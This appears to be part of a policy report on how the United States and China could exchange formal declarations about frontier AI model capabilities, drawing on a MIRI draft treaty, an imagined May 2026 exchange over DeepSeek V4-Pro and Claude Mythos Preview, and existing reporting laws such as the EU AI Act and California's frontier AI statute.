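Formal endorsement would matter most in a later dispute, because an official who has signed a table of scores cannot easily deny having agreed to it. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI would be hard to invoke in a dispute because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, no written statement from the meeting included it. The table would work better with raw scores than with one country's lag behind the other in months, because the lag depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, and neither government would accept weights that made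 its own country look worse.

An American company can stop publishing overnight, whereas a formal declaration regime could also require notice before a country withdraws. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the other government would still receive figures and could prepare to rely on its own intelligence.

Governments would gain the right to ask each other questions only under the full MIRI treaty, not in the early stages. A government would have to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could ask whether anyone had ordered it and would know when to expect a reply.

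Rules requiring a reply do not guarantee one. Shoker and colleagues recall that China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. A deadline would at least make a failure to reply a breach that the other side could cite. The MIRI draft also allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites in each country a year. But a council that includes both the United States and China must approve them unanimously, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

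### An imagined exchange on 1 May 2026

Suppose that on 1 May 2026 the two governments had exchanged declarations about one model each. China's would have covered DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the American one would have covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could use.

| Entry on the form | What Washington learns about V4-Pro | What Beijing learns about Mythos Preview |
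|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Almost nothing, since anyone can run the weights | Something, since Chinese testers cannot run the model |
| Hacking results without safeguards | Little, since American testers can measure them | A lot |
| Hardware that runs the model | Something | Something |
| Who can use the model | Nothing, since anyone can download it | The names of any users that Anthropic has kept private |

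Washington could check most of the Chinese form itself, just as CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores. American officials would have been more interested in facts they could not learn from the weights, such as whether DeepSeek was testing a stronger model and which chips it had used to train V4. They had accused the company of using smuggled Nvidia chips. But the MIRI list covers only the hardware that runs a system, so China could truthfully list the Huawei chips that served DeepSeek's customers and leave out the chips that trained the model.

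The American form would have told Beijing more. Chinese officials knew that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking but could not measure how good. If the form reported six successes in ten attempts at a simulated network attack, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would be 26 to 88 per cent. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would narrow to 50 to 70 per cent. A useful declaration would therefore state the number of attempts as well as the score.

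Such a figure could help Beijing decide how urgently Chinese banks and power companies should repair their software. It would also give Chinese developers a target, though not instructions for building a similar model. Beijing would have to consider whether the figure was honest, since Shoker and colleagues warn that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' capabilities. Washington could exaggerate to discourage a competitor, or understate to avoid alarming one.

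By the autumn, Anthropic had published success rates at writing attacks for both Mythos and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If it had also shared the test, Chinese researchers could have run GLM-5.3 on it themselves. If their result had matched Anthropic's, Beijing would have had some reason to trust the figure for Mythos too.

### What the asymmetry means for signing

In this exchange, China receives scores that it cannot measure itself, while the United States can already measure the scores it receives. China therefore has a good reason to sign a form limited to capability, and the United States has little reason to. These incentives change if the form covers chips and data centres. A Chinese developer that admitted using restricted hardware would invite American sanctions, while American companies often announce their chip purchases to impress investors.

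Talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to former officials cited by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chan argued that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The obvious bargain would trade American test results for Chinese facts about hardware and training, but neither government could verify the other's half without inspections, and each would be giving up a secret it had worked hard to protect.

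Each government could instead declare its country's most capable model, released or not. That sounds fairer, but if Beijing had named V4-Pro again on 1 May, Washington would not have known whether this was true, whether Beijing had failed to ask other Chinese developers, or whether it was hiding a military model.

Politics also limits who could receive the data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He might accept an exchange between two governments, but almost certainly not the MIRI treaty's international body, which would test models itself and give governments a summary.

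Washington would gain more from declarations if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, as Alibaba has stopped doing for its largest models. But China would then have more to hide, and so less reason to sign. The two governments may find it easiest to agree on a declaration form while one of them still considers it unnecessary.

### Where governments would get the data

Each government's declarations would depend on what it can require companies to report. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. Some rules already exist, although legislators wrote them for other purposes.

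| Source | Models covered | What officials receive | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, documentation on request and reports of serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Above 10^26 operations | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models used internally | In force since January 2026 |
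| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's rules on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | In force since August 2023 |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Models that developers choose to submit | Access to the model | Voluntary |

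California's law comes closest to covering unreleased models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summary does not have to include benchmark scores. Because it goes to the state, the federal government would need California's cooperation or its own law to get the information.

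The thresholds could miss an important Chinese model even if both countries adopted them. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to pre-train V4-Pro, which is just below the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one. Later training may have raised the total above the European threshold, but is very unlikely to have raised it above the Californian one.

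The AI Act obliges European officials to protect trade secrets, so they could not freely pass on what they receive. But companies that have prepared test results for Brussels could give them to their own government with little extra work. The European duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to organisations in Britain and the United States. Euro-area finance ministers nonetheless discussed the model as a threat to financial stability, according to The Next Web.

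Chinese filings are numerous, but they would help less than one might expect because officials mainly check whether a public chatbot's answers are acceptable. The national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but it does not test how well a model can hack. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* similarly describes China's review as closely tied to control of information. The rules also exempt models that developers do not offer to the Chinese public. Beijing could demand capability scores from DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the existing forms do not collect them.

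American officials can get much better data when companies cooperate. On 5 May 2026, four days after the imagined exchange, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says the companies may provide versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. These tests could supply the unreleased scores Beijing lacks, though a company that gives CAISI a model with weakened or no safeguards would probably object if the results went to China.

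Companies could also withdraw from voluntary testing. The Next Web argues that such testing depends partly on a credible threat of legislation, which the Trump administration weakens by preferring light regulation. An executive order in June 2026 began to build a classified process for evaluating AI models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society describes it as voluntary, contested and incomplete. If the United States promised Beijing regular declarations based on voluntary testing, one company's refusal to take part could put the country in breach.

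Congress could close the gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the same week of June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. To support declarations, a federal law would have to require reporting of capability results for internal models and allow officials to share some of those results abroad.

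*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that when the British and American institutes agreed to share information in 2024, they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Since even allies started cautiously, two rivals are unlikely to begin with their most secret models.

### Objections and replies

A declaration could reveal a lead that the other country did not know about. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* replies that leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical measures, so sharing them would hardly change the balance between the countries. This argument is persuasive for trends such as how capability grows with computing power, but less so for a model like Mythos Preview, whose abilities surprised many people outside Anthropic.

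Governments could reduce the risk by declaring capabilities as ranges. The United States might say only that a model completes a certain network attack more than half the time. China would then know to improve its defences without learning the precise size of the American lead. Declaring ranges would not remove the danger, described in research on AI races, that a government takes fewer precautions when it learns its rival is close.

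Opponents can also argue that an official signature would make false figures more convincing, and that unchecked AI declarations could mislead people as the Soviet Union's declarations on biological research may have done. Governments could mark each figure as checked or unchecked, so that officials do not mistake a rival's claim for a verified result. They could then test a sample of the models after release and compare the results with the declarations. A state that expected such tests would risk more by lying, but it could still lie about models it never released.

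The MIRI draft also relies on insiders. It would protect people who report falsified declarations, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent them from reporting, and offer them asylum abroad. This might work for an employee of an American company, but a Chinese engineer on a military project would take a far greater risk. Beijing is also unlikely to sign a treaty that rewards its citizens for informing on it.

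Declarations would largely duplicate public data for released open-weight models. Officials could leave those scores out with little loss and have more time for entries that public sources cannot supply, above all unreleased models and results from tests run without safeguards. If the duplicate scores are included, a government can compare them with public ones to judge how honestly the other side fills in the form.

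Finally, AI results go out of date quickly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, so the figures in an annual declaration would be about 7.5 points behind on average, almost as much as the 8-point gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. With quarterly reports, the average lag would fall to about 1.9 points.

More frequent reports would still miss sudden jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by 8 points in a single release, which would have left a quarterly report filed the day before badly out of date. An AI agreement could borrow New START's practice of notifying individual changes and require a notice within days whenever a model, released or not, passed an agreed score. The two governments would have to keep raising that score as models improved, or the notices would soon cover almost every new model.
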